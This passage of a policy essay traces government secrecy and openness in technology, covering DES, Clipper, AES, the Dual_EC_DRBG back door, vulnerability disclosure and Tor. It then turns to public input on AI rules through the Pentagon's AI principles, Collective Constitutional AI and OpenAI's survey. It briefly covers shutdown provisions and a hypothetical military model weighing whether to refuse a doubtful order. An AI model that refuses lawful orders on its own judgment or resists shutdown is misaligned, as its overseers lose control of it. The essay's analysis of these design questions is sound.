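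They could check the length of the key. A 56-bit key has 2<sup>56</sup> possible values, or about 72 thousand trillion. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, imagined a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that would try every key in about 20 hours. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, which an intelligence agency could easily afford. The NSA had wanted an even shorter key. IBM began with 64 bits, the agency pressed for 48, and they compromised on 56, according to an NSA history quoted by SolarSPELL, a digital library. Each bit removed halves an attacker's work, so the cut from 64 to 56 made the search 256 times easier.

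Critics could not tell whether the S-boxes hid a trap. The tables were public and plainly not random, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for choosing them secret, and a carefully strengthened table would have looked odd too. In its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. The underlying study was classified, so the critics could not verify these findings.

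The answer came from outsiders in 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the outputs. If the S-boxes turn certain input differences into certain output differences more often than chance would, the attacker can gradually work out the key. DES resisted this far better than it would have with random S-boxes. Biham and Shamir noted in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that, shortly before the book went to press, the IBM designer Don Coppersmith revealed that his team had known about the method in 1974. In his 1994 paper *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith described the safeguards and calculated that an attacker would need more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of chosen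 messages.

IBM had kept quiet because the NSA asked it to, according to the journalist Steven Levy. The method worked against many other ciphers, and publishing the reasons for the S-boxes would have revealed it. (Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld their methods when they announced in December 2026 that AI had found weaknesses in some cryptography.) The secrecy made a sound design look suspicious for about fifteen years.

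According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), Richard George, who served on one of the NSA's evaluation teams, said the agency had wanted DES to be as strong as possible because American banks and agencies would rely on it. "It had to be as good as advertised," he said. That fits the S-boxes but is hard to square with the request for a 48-bit key, so it would be too generous to conclude that the NSA was simply helping. Good S-boxes and a short key protected Americans from clever attackers with little money but left the cipher within reach of an agency with a great deal. By 1998 breaking it no longer took so much money, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

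### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and this time kept the algorithm itself secret inside tamper-resistant hardware.

Every Clipper chip had a permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, a 16-bit checksum and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a recording could read the serial number, collect the two halves of the permanent key and decrypt the call. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it received a block with a valid checksum.

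The government invited five outside cryptographers to study Skipjack under secrecy rules, and in July 1993 they reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking it. They seem to have been right. Within months of the NSA publishing the cipher in 1998, academics broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but not the full version. However, the panel's report covered only the cipher, not the system built around it.

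Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the flaw in that system without seeing Skipjack. He had prototype cards to test, and he noticed that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 he showed that a user could feed random blocks to a card until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. If the user sent that block with a call, the other chip would decrypt the call normally, but the police could not unlock it.

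Blaze's access to the device resembled the supervised use of an AI system that a ministry might offer to outside testers. He could find out how the device behaved but not why. The cleared panel could read the cipher but had agreed to answer a narrower question. A government that wanted to find its own mistakes would have needed both kinds of review.

The administration also asked the public for comment, and the replies were overwhelmingly hostile. It adopted the standard anyway in February 1994, but made it voluntary. Buyers ignored it because businesses, especially foreign ones, had little reason to choose telephones whose calls the American government could decrypt. The scheme had effectively failed by 1996.

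### An open competition

When NIST began replacing DES in 1997, it asked for comments on the requirements before it asked for ciphers. It then ran a public competition, open to foreigners as well as Americans, to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

| Stage | Candidates | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions, to June 1998 | 21 entries, of which NIST accepted 15 as complete | Teams from about a dozen countries published their designs and their reasons |
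| First round, August 1998 to August 1999 | 15 | Anyone could attack them; researchers broke or damaged several, and met in California and Rome to compare results |
| Second round, August 1999 to October 2000 | MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish | Researchers tested speed and security margins on many kinds of hardware, and met in New York |
| Selection, October 2000 | Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen | NIST published a long report on its choice, and took further comments before adopting the standard in 2001 |

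Competitors had a strong motive to look for flaws in each other's work and were among the few people able to find them. The winning design, Rijndael, was also easier to trust. It has an S-box too, but the table comes from a short published formula, so anyone can recompute it and see that nobody inserted special values. NIST considered all the finalists secure enough and gave reasons for preferring Rijndael.

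The NSA advised NIST during the competition but did not choose the winner. In 2003 the American government approved AES for its own classified information, with longer keys for Top Secret material. Because the government relied on the same cipher as everyone else, it had a reason to fix any flaws, and outsiders could see that it shared the risk.

Open review still provides only limited evidence that a cipher is secure. No one has proved that AES is secure. People trust it because many capable attackers have failed to break it, but an intelligence agency could in principle know a method of attack that they don't, as the NSA did with DES for about fifteen years.

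### A back door that reviewers could see but not prove

Encryption also needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict a computer's keys can read its messages. In 2006 NIST recommended four methods of generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, which the standard printed without explaining where they came from. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number gives another point, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The generator starts with a secret number *s*. It calculates *sQ* and releases most of one coordinate as its random output. It then calculates *sP* and uses a coordinate of that point as the next secret number.

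Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person sees some output, tries the 65,536 possible values of the 16 bits that the generator dropped and so recovers *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which contains the next secret number. From then on, that person can predict everything the generator will produce.

Such a *d* must exist, given how the curve works, but outsiders could not tell whether anyone knew it. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, explained this at a conference in August 2007 and were careful not to accuse anyone. Other cryptographers had already found that the output was slightly biased, and the method was far slower than the alternatives. NIST could easily have ruled out a hidden *d* by printing new points produced by a public procedure. An appendix let users generate their own points,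 but in practice manufacturers who wanted government certification had to use the printed ones.

NIST left the method in place for six more years. In September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked, NIST advised against using the method. It withdrew the method the following April. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, a security company, $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

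The review worked in that outsiders identified the exact danger within about a year. But NIST had no duty to answer them, and it had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked. Its outside advisers later told it to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice independently. Publishing a design and accepting comments does little good if the body receiving the comments can't evaluate them or doesn't have to reply.

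The episode also showed that an intruder can take over someone else's back door. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes equipment for corporate and government networks, found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that the firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG and that an intruder had replaced *Q*. Anyone who knew the matching *d* could then read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

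### A committee for deciding what to reveal

The American government also finds weaknesses that it did not create. A "zero-day" is a software flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. An agency that finds one can tell the maker, who will repair it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying. Since 2010 the government has had a standing procedure for making that choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

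Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw. The agency that finds the flaw describes it and recommends disclosure or secrecy. A secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect them. If they can't agree, the board votes. An agency told to disclose has seven business days to do it. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews that decision each year, or within a day of learning that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw. The board can also choose a middle option, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

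The board includes the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command, which want flaws to exploit. Other members, including the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, State and Energy, have systems, companies or foreign relations to protect. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, the board weighs how widely people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how valuable it is for intelligence or policing. It also considers the effect on American companies and relations with allies. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping the flaw secret.

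Most of what the public knows about the Vulnerabilities Equities Process came out because of outside pressure. The government did not admit that the process existed until 2014, when it was denying a report that the NSA had secretly exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. A lawsuit made the first charter public in 2016. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the second charter followed worldwide attacks that used hacking tools the government had lost. In one, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, a tool stolen from the NSA helped disable computers in British hospitals. The White House said that publishing the new charter would build confidence and show who took part in the process, according to Lawfare's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter*.

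Officials long claimed to disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but gave no totals. The one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gave the first published count. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 reviewed in earlier years. The office did not know how many of the 39 vendors had fixed, because no intelligence agency collects that information.

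If 39 flaws were nine-tenths of the total, agencies withheld only about four that year, but nobody outside the government can tell whether the old percentage still applied. The process also exempts flaws that agencies buy under nondisclosure agreements or receive from foreign partners under certain arrangements, and these may be some of the most useful. A flaw can count as disclosed after agencies have exploited it for years. A 2017 RAND study cited in Zero Day found that one set of flaws generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or a new version of the software removed them.

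Critics have objected to the board's membership as well as the numbers. Only government agencies sit on it, so nobody from outside them represents the people whose computers are at risk. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 figures, told Zero Day that the public cannot see how often the agencies that attack outvote those that defend. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, doubted that the board could measure the risk, because even software makers often don't know where their code has ended up.

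The rules are also easy to break or change. Between 2010 and 2013 the agencies largely failed to follow the process, according to Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser. When the 2017 charter appeared, Andi Wilson of New America, a think tank, warned that it was "policy not law" and that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen", as FCW reported in *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). Congress has since made the annual reports compulsory but not the process itself. The process also relies on a board designed to debate flaws one at a time, which would struggle with thousands. Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar, and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* (September 2026) that AI was about to uncover so many new flaws that the process had to change.

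Despite these faults, the process regularly lets agencies that would suffer from a secret argue against keeping it, and it makes secrecy temporary by default. The design criteria for DES were kept secret without either protection.

### Why the Navy gave away Tor

In the mid-1990s Paul Syverson, Michael Reed and David Goldschlag at the US Naval Research Laboratory wanted to hide who was talking to whom on the internet. Encryption hides a message's contents, but anyone watching the network can still see where it comes from and where it goes. Their method, onion routing, wraps a message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of computers. Each computer removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the message next, so no single computer can identify both the sender and the destination.

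The network would have been nearly useless to the Navy if only the Navy had used it. Suppose its only users are forty naval investigators. The operator of a foreign website can't tell which of them is visiting, but knows that the visitor works for the US Navy. If a million other people also use the network, the same visit reveals almost nothing. The computers in the chain must also belong to different owners, since anyone who watches both ends of the chain can match the traffic by its timing.

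Syverson therefore worked with two programmers, Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson, on Tor, a version for everyone. They opened the network in the early 2000s and released the code under a free licence so that outsiders could check it and run relays. A non-profit took over in 2006, still funded largely by the American government.

The Navy could not control who else used Tor. Dissidents and journalists used it, but so did drug dealers. Documents that Snowden leaked showed the NSA struggling to identify Tor users, so one part of the government was trying to defeat a system that another part was funding. Even if the government had stopped the funding, it could not have taken the software back.

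### When release served the state

The United States gained most from releases where other people's use made the technology more valuable to the government itself. Tor is the clearest example. AES is another, because agencies buy much of their equipment from ordinary companies and benefit when thousands of researchers test the cipher inside it. For a military AI system that plans campaigns, this is a reason to release the safety methods and behaviour specifications, which outsiders can improve by finding faults in them, but not the whole system, which does not become more useful when foreigners use it.

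Release was also easier when the state could keep an advantage. With GPS, it kept control of the satellites and a separate military signal. Supervised use of an AI model would allow finer control than GPS, because a satellite's signal reaches everyone below it. The state could not control how Tor was used after release, and the same would be true of shared model weights. The Navy accepted this because Tor could hide Navy users only if other people used it too. An AI that plans military campaigns would still work if it were kept secret.

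In several cases the secret was losing its value anyway. Ground stations were already correcting the degraded GPS signal, and someone else may find the same software flaw at any time. But governments sometimes keep secrets that are losing their value. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academics in the United States published the idea independently in 1976, and companies built products on it, but GCHQ did not publicly acknowledge its work until 1997.

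The British case shows that these examples are a biased sample. Historians can study the technologies that states released or lost control of, but not the ones that are still secret, so the record makes governments look more open than they are. The record is also weak evidence of what a government would do with a technology that gave it a large and lasting lead, since no government gave up such a lead in these releases.

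Trust mattered most when governments needed people to adopt a technology voluntarily. Buyers rejected Clipper because they could not inspect it and because it was designed to let the government decrypt their communications. They accepted AES after foreigners had competed to design it and cryptographers around the world had tried to break it. A ministry that wanted allies to rely on its AI would also have to earn their trust, and having experts with security clearances vouch for the system might not be enough.

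Delay reduced the value of what outsiders learned. The public waited seventeen years after Reagan's promise for an undegraded GPS signal, and about twenty years for the reasoning behind the DES S-boxes. That explanation was still worth having because the S-boxes were in use when it came. But developers replace AI models within months, so a ministry that released a behaviour specification after twenty years would be describing a system it had stopped using long before.

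## 2018 to 2025: two ways of asking the public how an AI system should behave

Outsiders can judge an AI system after it is built, as cryptographers usually do with a cipher, but a government or company can also ask them what rules the system should follow before training it. In 2018 and 2019 the Pentagon sought views on ethical principles for all its AI, including its use in war, but only in general terms. From 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI asked members of the public about specific chatbot behavior, but only for civilian products.

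### The Defense Innovation Board

In July 2018 the Defense Department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee of technology executives and academics, to propose ethical principles for military AI. The board's chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The department had a practical reason to ask, because Google employees had recently protested against Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone footage, and the company had promised to leave the project. Inside Defense noted that workers at several technology companies still opposed defence work when the board approved its plan that October.

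During its 15-month study, the Defense Innovation Board consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments, according to its 2019 report, *AI Principles*. It held closed expert meetings at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and planned a public session alongside each. It cancelled the public session at Harvard because advisory committees must announce public meetings in the Federal Register, and a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes it. The closed meetings included people who disagreed sharply about military AI. The board listed a retired general, a Red Cross adviser and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots among the participants, as well as Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic.

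About two dozen people spoke for up to five minutes each at the open session at Stanford in April 2019, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics*. Charles Allen, a Pentagon lawyer, began by arguing that the laws of war already apply to AI and that better identification of targets could save civilians. In replies reported by C4ISRNET (2019), Marta Kosmyna, the campaign organiser, said that with autonomous weapons it would be unclear whether to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, pointed out that a weapon can hit exactly what it aims at and still kill the wrong person.

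Some speakers made detailed proposals. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technology, wanted a central register of the military's autonomous systems, overseen by the inspector general and committees of Congress. This would have given legislators particular systems to ask about. The institute also wanted testers to try to trick AI systems into making unethical decisions. The board's 12 recommendations included a scheme for sorting AI uses by risk, but no register.

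The Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019) contains written comments from 17 people and organisations, several of them defence contractors. The Arms Control Association wanted weapons to disarm themselves or return to base if they lost contact with their operators, and wanted AI kept out of any decision to start a nuclear attack. Toby Walsh, an AI professor, argued that an army could get the humanitarian benefits of AI without full autonomy, for example from a weapon that decides when *not* to fire. Another commenter feared that too much caution in testing would leave the country behind. The commenters volunteered and already followed the subject, so their comments are better evidence of which arguments existed than of what Americans thought.

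More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials "cross-examined" the draft to see whether it would work in practice. The board also ran a tabletop exercise and a classified session that tested the principles against current intelligence on how AI might be used in war. Members of the public had no chance to answer objections raised in the classified session. The board said the officers had helped it refine its recommendations without weakening military effectiveness.

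The Defense Innovation Board approved the principles unanimously on October 31, 2019, at Georgetown University. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record a debate about the "off switch" before the vote. The draft said that AI systems should be able to shut down a misbehaving system. A colleague told Breaking Defense that Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the board, felt strongly that the word "human" should appear. The members settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

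The public spoke only after the vote. Each speaker had two minutes, and the rules barred board members from replying. Some comments were about AI, but others were about troops in Syria, medical care for veterans or contracts. The clearest recorded change to the text therefore came from a board member, and it is hard to trace any change to a member of the public.

### Five principles, edited

The Department of Defense adopted five principles on February 21, 2020, and reaffirmed them the following year. The principles, as published in the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, closely follow the board's proposals, with some differences.

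| Principle | What the board proposed | What the department adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings use appropriate judgment and answer for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI | Department personnel use appropriate judgment "and care" and answer for development, deployment and use; outcomes are gone |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Deliberate steps to "minimize" unintended bias; no mention of harm |
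| Traceable | Technical experts understand the systems, whose methods, data and design can be audited | The same, but for all "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | A well-defined domain of use, with lifelong testing of safety, security and robustness | Well-defined uses, with lifelong testing of safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a human or a machine can shut down those that escalate or otherwise misbehave | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can shut down those that misbehave; no mention of humans, machines or escalation |

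Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that lawyers had made most of the changes and that the "spirit and intent" survived, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. He pointed out that the new "traceable" principle covered more people than the board's version, but the other changes mostly gave the department more room. A system can be effective in ordinary conditions without being robust in unusual ones, and a promise to reduce bias is easier to keep than a promise to avoid it. The changes removed the word that Hillis had fought for, which had lasted less than four months.

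The board could not prevent this, because it was only advisory and the department alone decided what to adopt. The board had also written that it did not intend the principles to restrict the department's capabilities, which made it unlikely to accept the strictest proposals, such as requiring human control of every weapon. Breaking Defense noted that the board's scheme could permit a weapon that chose its own human targets, as long as people remained responsible for the result. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) criticized the adopted version for containing little detail about the battlefield.

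The larger gap was that the board asked only for opinions on military AI in general, and nobody outside the department had a say on any particular system. Allen used Project Maven as an example in his speech, but the board did not ask the audience how many civilians Maven could mislabel before analysts should stop relying on it, or who should have to check its output. The principles don't answer such questions either. An engineer deciding whether a model should refuse a doubtful order learns little from a requirement to use "appropriate" judgment, and supporters of opposite answers could both claim to follow it. That vagueness helped the board reach agreement, but six years later the principles did little to settle the Pentagon's dispute with its AI suppliers.

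### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked about a thousand Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a language model on the resulting rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) said they believed the model was the first to be trained on principles collected from the public in this way.

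The method depends on Constitutional AI, which Anthropic had introduced the year before. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model drafts answers to difficult requests, criticises and revises them in light of the principles, and is trained on the revisions. It then produces pairs of answers, and a model judges which answer in each pair better fits one of the principles. Those judgments become the reward in further training. Changing the list changes what the training rewards, so the public can influence a model by writing principles in plain English.

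A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race, which its system did not track. The researchers also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. Only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT at the time, so the sample probably represents the better-informed part of the country.

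The participants used Polis, an online tool for large group discussions. It shows each person short statements by others, one at a time, to agree with, disagree with or pass on. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

Only 275 statements remained after moderators removed those that were repetitive, offensive, unintelligible or irrelevant. Some of those removed as irrelevant might matter a great deal to a citizen. For example, the moderators rejected a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model the power to do so. That was a reasonable judgment about the method, but it meant that participants could not vote on whether their AI should inform on its users.

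The researchers did not simply take the most popular statements. Polis compares everyone's voting records and sorts people who vote alike into groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. For each statement *s*, the researchers estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree, and multiplied the results:

consensus(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one support a rule. About 83 percent of all participants then support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A rule with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so the second rule passes and the first fails, though their overall support is almost the same. A rule could pass only if at least 72.3 percent of each group agreed with it.

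The smaller group could block any rule it disliked, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates this safeguard when it describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority. But the safeguard protects only groups that Polis detects. If thirty participants belonged to a religious minority and voted like their neighbours on most questions, the software would divide them between the two large groups, and their objection to a particular rule would barely affect its score.

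### From two statements to one rule

One participant wrote that "AI should assist users with their questions, providing thoughtful and truthful answers". Another wrote that the AI "should work to help us with information in an honest manner". Both statements went to a vote and scored above the cut-off.

The researchers did not want an idea to count for more because several people had submitted it. Three of them separately looked for statements with much the same meaning, then settled disagreements by discussion. They merged two such statements into one about assisting users and providing information "in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner".

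The researchers still couldn't train on that, because a judge comparing two answers needs an instruction. They therefore rewrote every statement to begin "Choose the response that". The merged statement became an instruction to choose the answer that helps the user in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest way. When the model later produces one answer that admits uncertainty and another that bluffs, the judge should prefer the first, and training makes answers like it more likely.

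Nobody voted on the final rule, and the rewriting, though light, changed the meaning slightly. A participant who says an AI should be respectful may mean that it must meet a certain standard, whereas "choose the response that is most respectful" means being as respectful as possible, perhaps at the expense of frankness. The researchers kept 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work if the two sets of rules were similar in length.

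### How the public's model differed

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described what the AI should do more often than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random seeds.

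The two models were almost equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3 percent on a broad test of knowledge, against 72.4 for the standard one, and 85.6 against 85.2 on school mathematics. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, which asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them. Raters who talked to both models found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harm, one model was 22 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, which means raters would favour it about 53 times in 100. The paper calls this measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model was ahead.

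When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On opinion-poll questions, the public's model gave answers that were two or three points less like those of Americans of every political leaning than the standard model's were. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give a political opinion, in line with its rules on impartiality. People may want an AI to behave differently from themselves, so training a model to imitate public opinion does not necessarily produce what the public wants.

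These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model follows the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. Participants never saw how a model behaved under their rules, and they voted on each other's statements without discussing them.

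Participants in the experiment approved each principle on its own, and nobody asked them what should happen when two conflicted. This left the hardest choices to the model. For a military system, the same method would not settle how to weigh the risk of unlawful strikes against the risk of wrongful refusals.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the public constitution, on respect for disability rights. This was a modest result, since it was only one principle and Anthropic chose which one to take.

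### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in gathering democratic input on AI, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. One of the winning teams, led by Andrew Konya, had members of the public help write guidelines for how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. More than 1,500 people took part, and between 75 and 81 percent of people supported the resulting guidelines. The process took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, so cost is a poor excuse for a defence ministry not to consult the public. Several teams also found that opinions shifted quickly, even from day to day, so a ministry might have to ask more than once.

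By February 2025 OpenAI had run its own pilot studies with about 1,000 people. The survey that followed, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), served more to test the company's existing rules than to write new ones. Around 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

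OpenAI had one of its reasoning models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants did not read. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's discussion of the survey's limits suggests that it compared the answers two at a time. If so, random choices would have agreed with the model about half the time, so 80 percent is substantial but leaves plenty of disagreement. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

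The figure also depends on how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that a different model might rank the answers differently, and that this one had already been trained on data about human preferences. Part of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that, in one conversation, people wanted the AI to recognise an indirect hint of suicide. The automated method missed this preference. But a researcher cannot read a million people's responses, and OpenAI worried that people might not accept the results of a largely automated process as legitimate.

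Staff then reviewed the proposals. Some only clarified what the Spec already meant, while others changed its principles. OpenAI was less willing to change rules that stood higher in the chain of command. It adopted some proposals, put off others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It was cautious partly because participants had judged single conversations. A permissive rule may look harmless in one chat but help someone manipulate people on a large scale, and a participant comparing four answers cannot see that.

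That is a sensible reason to overrule a survey, but it also shows how easily the organisation in charge can find a reason to do so. OpenAI chose the requests, wrote most of the answers, interpreted the responses and decided which proposals to accept. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. A ministry would have similar reasons for overruling the public, and could say the most important ones were classified.

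OpenAI published the data, so others can check its interpretation. In a follow-up, OpenAI reused the requests to study the criteria by which people judged the answers. Participants could write their own criteria and score each one, using a plus sign for something the AI should do, a minus sign for something it should avoid, and a number up to ten for how much they cared. Huang and colleagues had not collected information on how much people cared, and had treated every approved statement as equally important. But OpenAI did not show participants each other's criteria, so the scores measure how strongly one person felt, not whether anyone else agreed.

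### Whether preferences can be combined

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, published an essay arguing that it would be unsafe and unethical to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One critic objected that there is no faithful way to combine human preferences on such a large scale. If so, an open project that asked everyone what the system should value would not get a usable answer.

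This objection rests on a mathematical result. Suppose a military model receives an order that may be unlawful. It could refuse, ask a senior officer and wait, or obey and record a warning. A ministry consults three groups of equal size, which rank the options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights lawyers | Refuse | Ask | Obey |
| Staff officers | Ask | Obey | Refuse |
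| Front-line soldiers | Obey | Refuse | Ask |

The soldiers want the model to obey, but would rather it refuse quickly than make them wait under fire while it asks. Each group's view makes sense, but two-thirds of the people prefer refusing to asking, two-thirds prefer asking to obeying, and two-thirds prefer obeying to refusing. So whichever option the ministry chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

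If the ministry held the votes in stages, their order would decide the result. If the first vote is between refusing and asking, refusing wins and then loses to obeying. If the first vote is between asking and obeying, asking wins and then loses to refusing. An official who knew the rankings could get any of the three outcomes and truthfully announce that a majority had voted for it.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns any method that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, whatever those individual rankings happen to be. No such method can meet three modest conditions at once:

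- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Polis avoids Arrow's theorem because it asks people to approve or reject each statement separately and doesn't produce a ranking. But a similar problem remains, because Polis forms its groups from people's votes on every statement. Votes about politeness can change who belongs to which group, and therefore whether a rule about privacy passes. Without a ranking, the model also has no guidance when two approved rules conflict. Scores for how much people care, like those in OpenAI's follow-up, also avoid the theorem, but then someone has to decide whether one person's eight means the same as another's.

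But the theorem applies to two people as well as to eight billion, so a committee of cleared officials faces the same problem unless one of them decides alone. It therefore doesn't justify leaving the decision to a secret project. Cycles like the one above also don't always occur. If the soldiers preferred asking to refusing, asking would beat both alternatives. The American participants in Anthropic's experiment mostly agreed with one another, although agreeing that an AI should be honest is easier than agreeing on what it should do with a doubtful order.

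The practical part of the objection is harder to answer. Nobody has tried these methods on a scale close to the world's population, and a thousand English readers in 19 countries represent it poorly. Translation, changing opinions and the choice of questions would all affect the outcome, and people who live under censorship might not say what they think.

A ministry can still learn from consulting people without finding one correct summary of their preferences. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the aim should be principles people widely regard as fair, not the one true morality. In the example above, the ministry learns that the soldiers object to the wait rather than to asking itself. It could therefore have the model ask a senior officer but refuse if no reply came within thirty seconds. That option was not on the original list, and both soldiers and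 lawyers might accept it. Consultation can also show which rules almost everyone rejects and which groups would suffer from a mistake.

Consultation used this way informs the ministry's decision, but the ministry still has to make it and take responsibility for it. The ministry could also ignore everything it heard. To guard against that, it could publish what people said, what it decided and why it rejected some suggestions, at least for the rules it can discuss openly. OpenAI gave some of its reasons for rejecting proposals, while the board at Georgetown, which had already voted, gave the speakers no answer.

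## 2023 to 2025: would a secret government AI project tell anyone?

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public about products they hoped the public would use. A government with a secret AI project would have no customers to reassure and more to lose by talking. Between 2023 and 2025, a few writers, including former employees of OpenAI and the Pentagon, argued about whether such a project was coming and whom it would tell. Their work was mostly essays and forum posts, which contain more reasoning than evidence. Two older works of formal theory help test their arguments, though.

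### When a well-behaved system looks like an attack

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns systems that escape their makers' control. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay posted in 2023, also considers a system that does exactly what its makers want. It imagines someone who is about to switch on such a system but must first explain the plan to every person on Earth, one at a time. Each listener gets a gun and may shoot the person to stop the plan. The essay guesses that the person would be dead before reaching the hundredth listener, because so many people would expect to lose a religion, a job or a way of life. States might react similarly and bomb the data centres, preferring the risk of war to life under somebody else's values.

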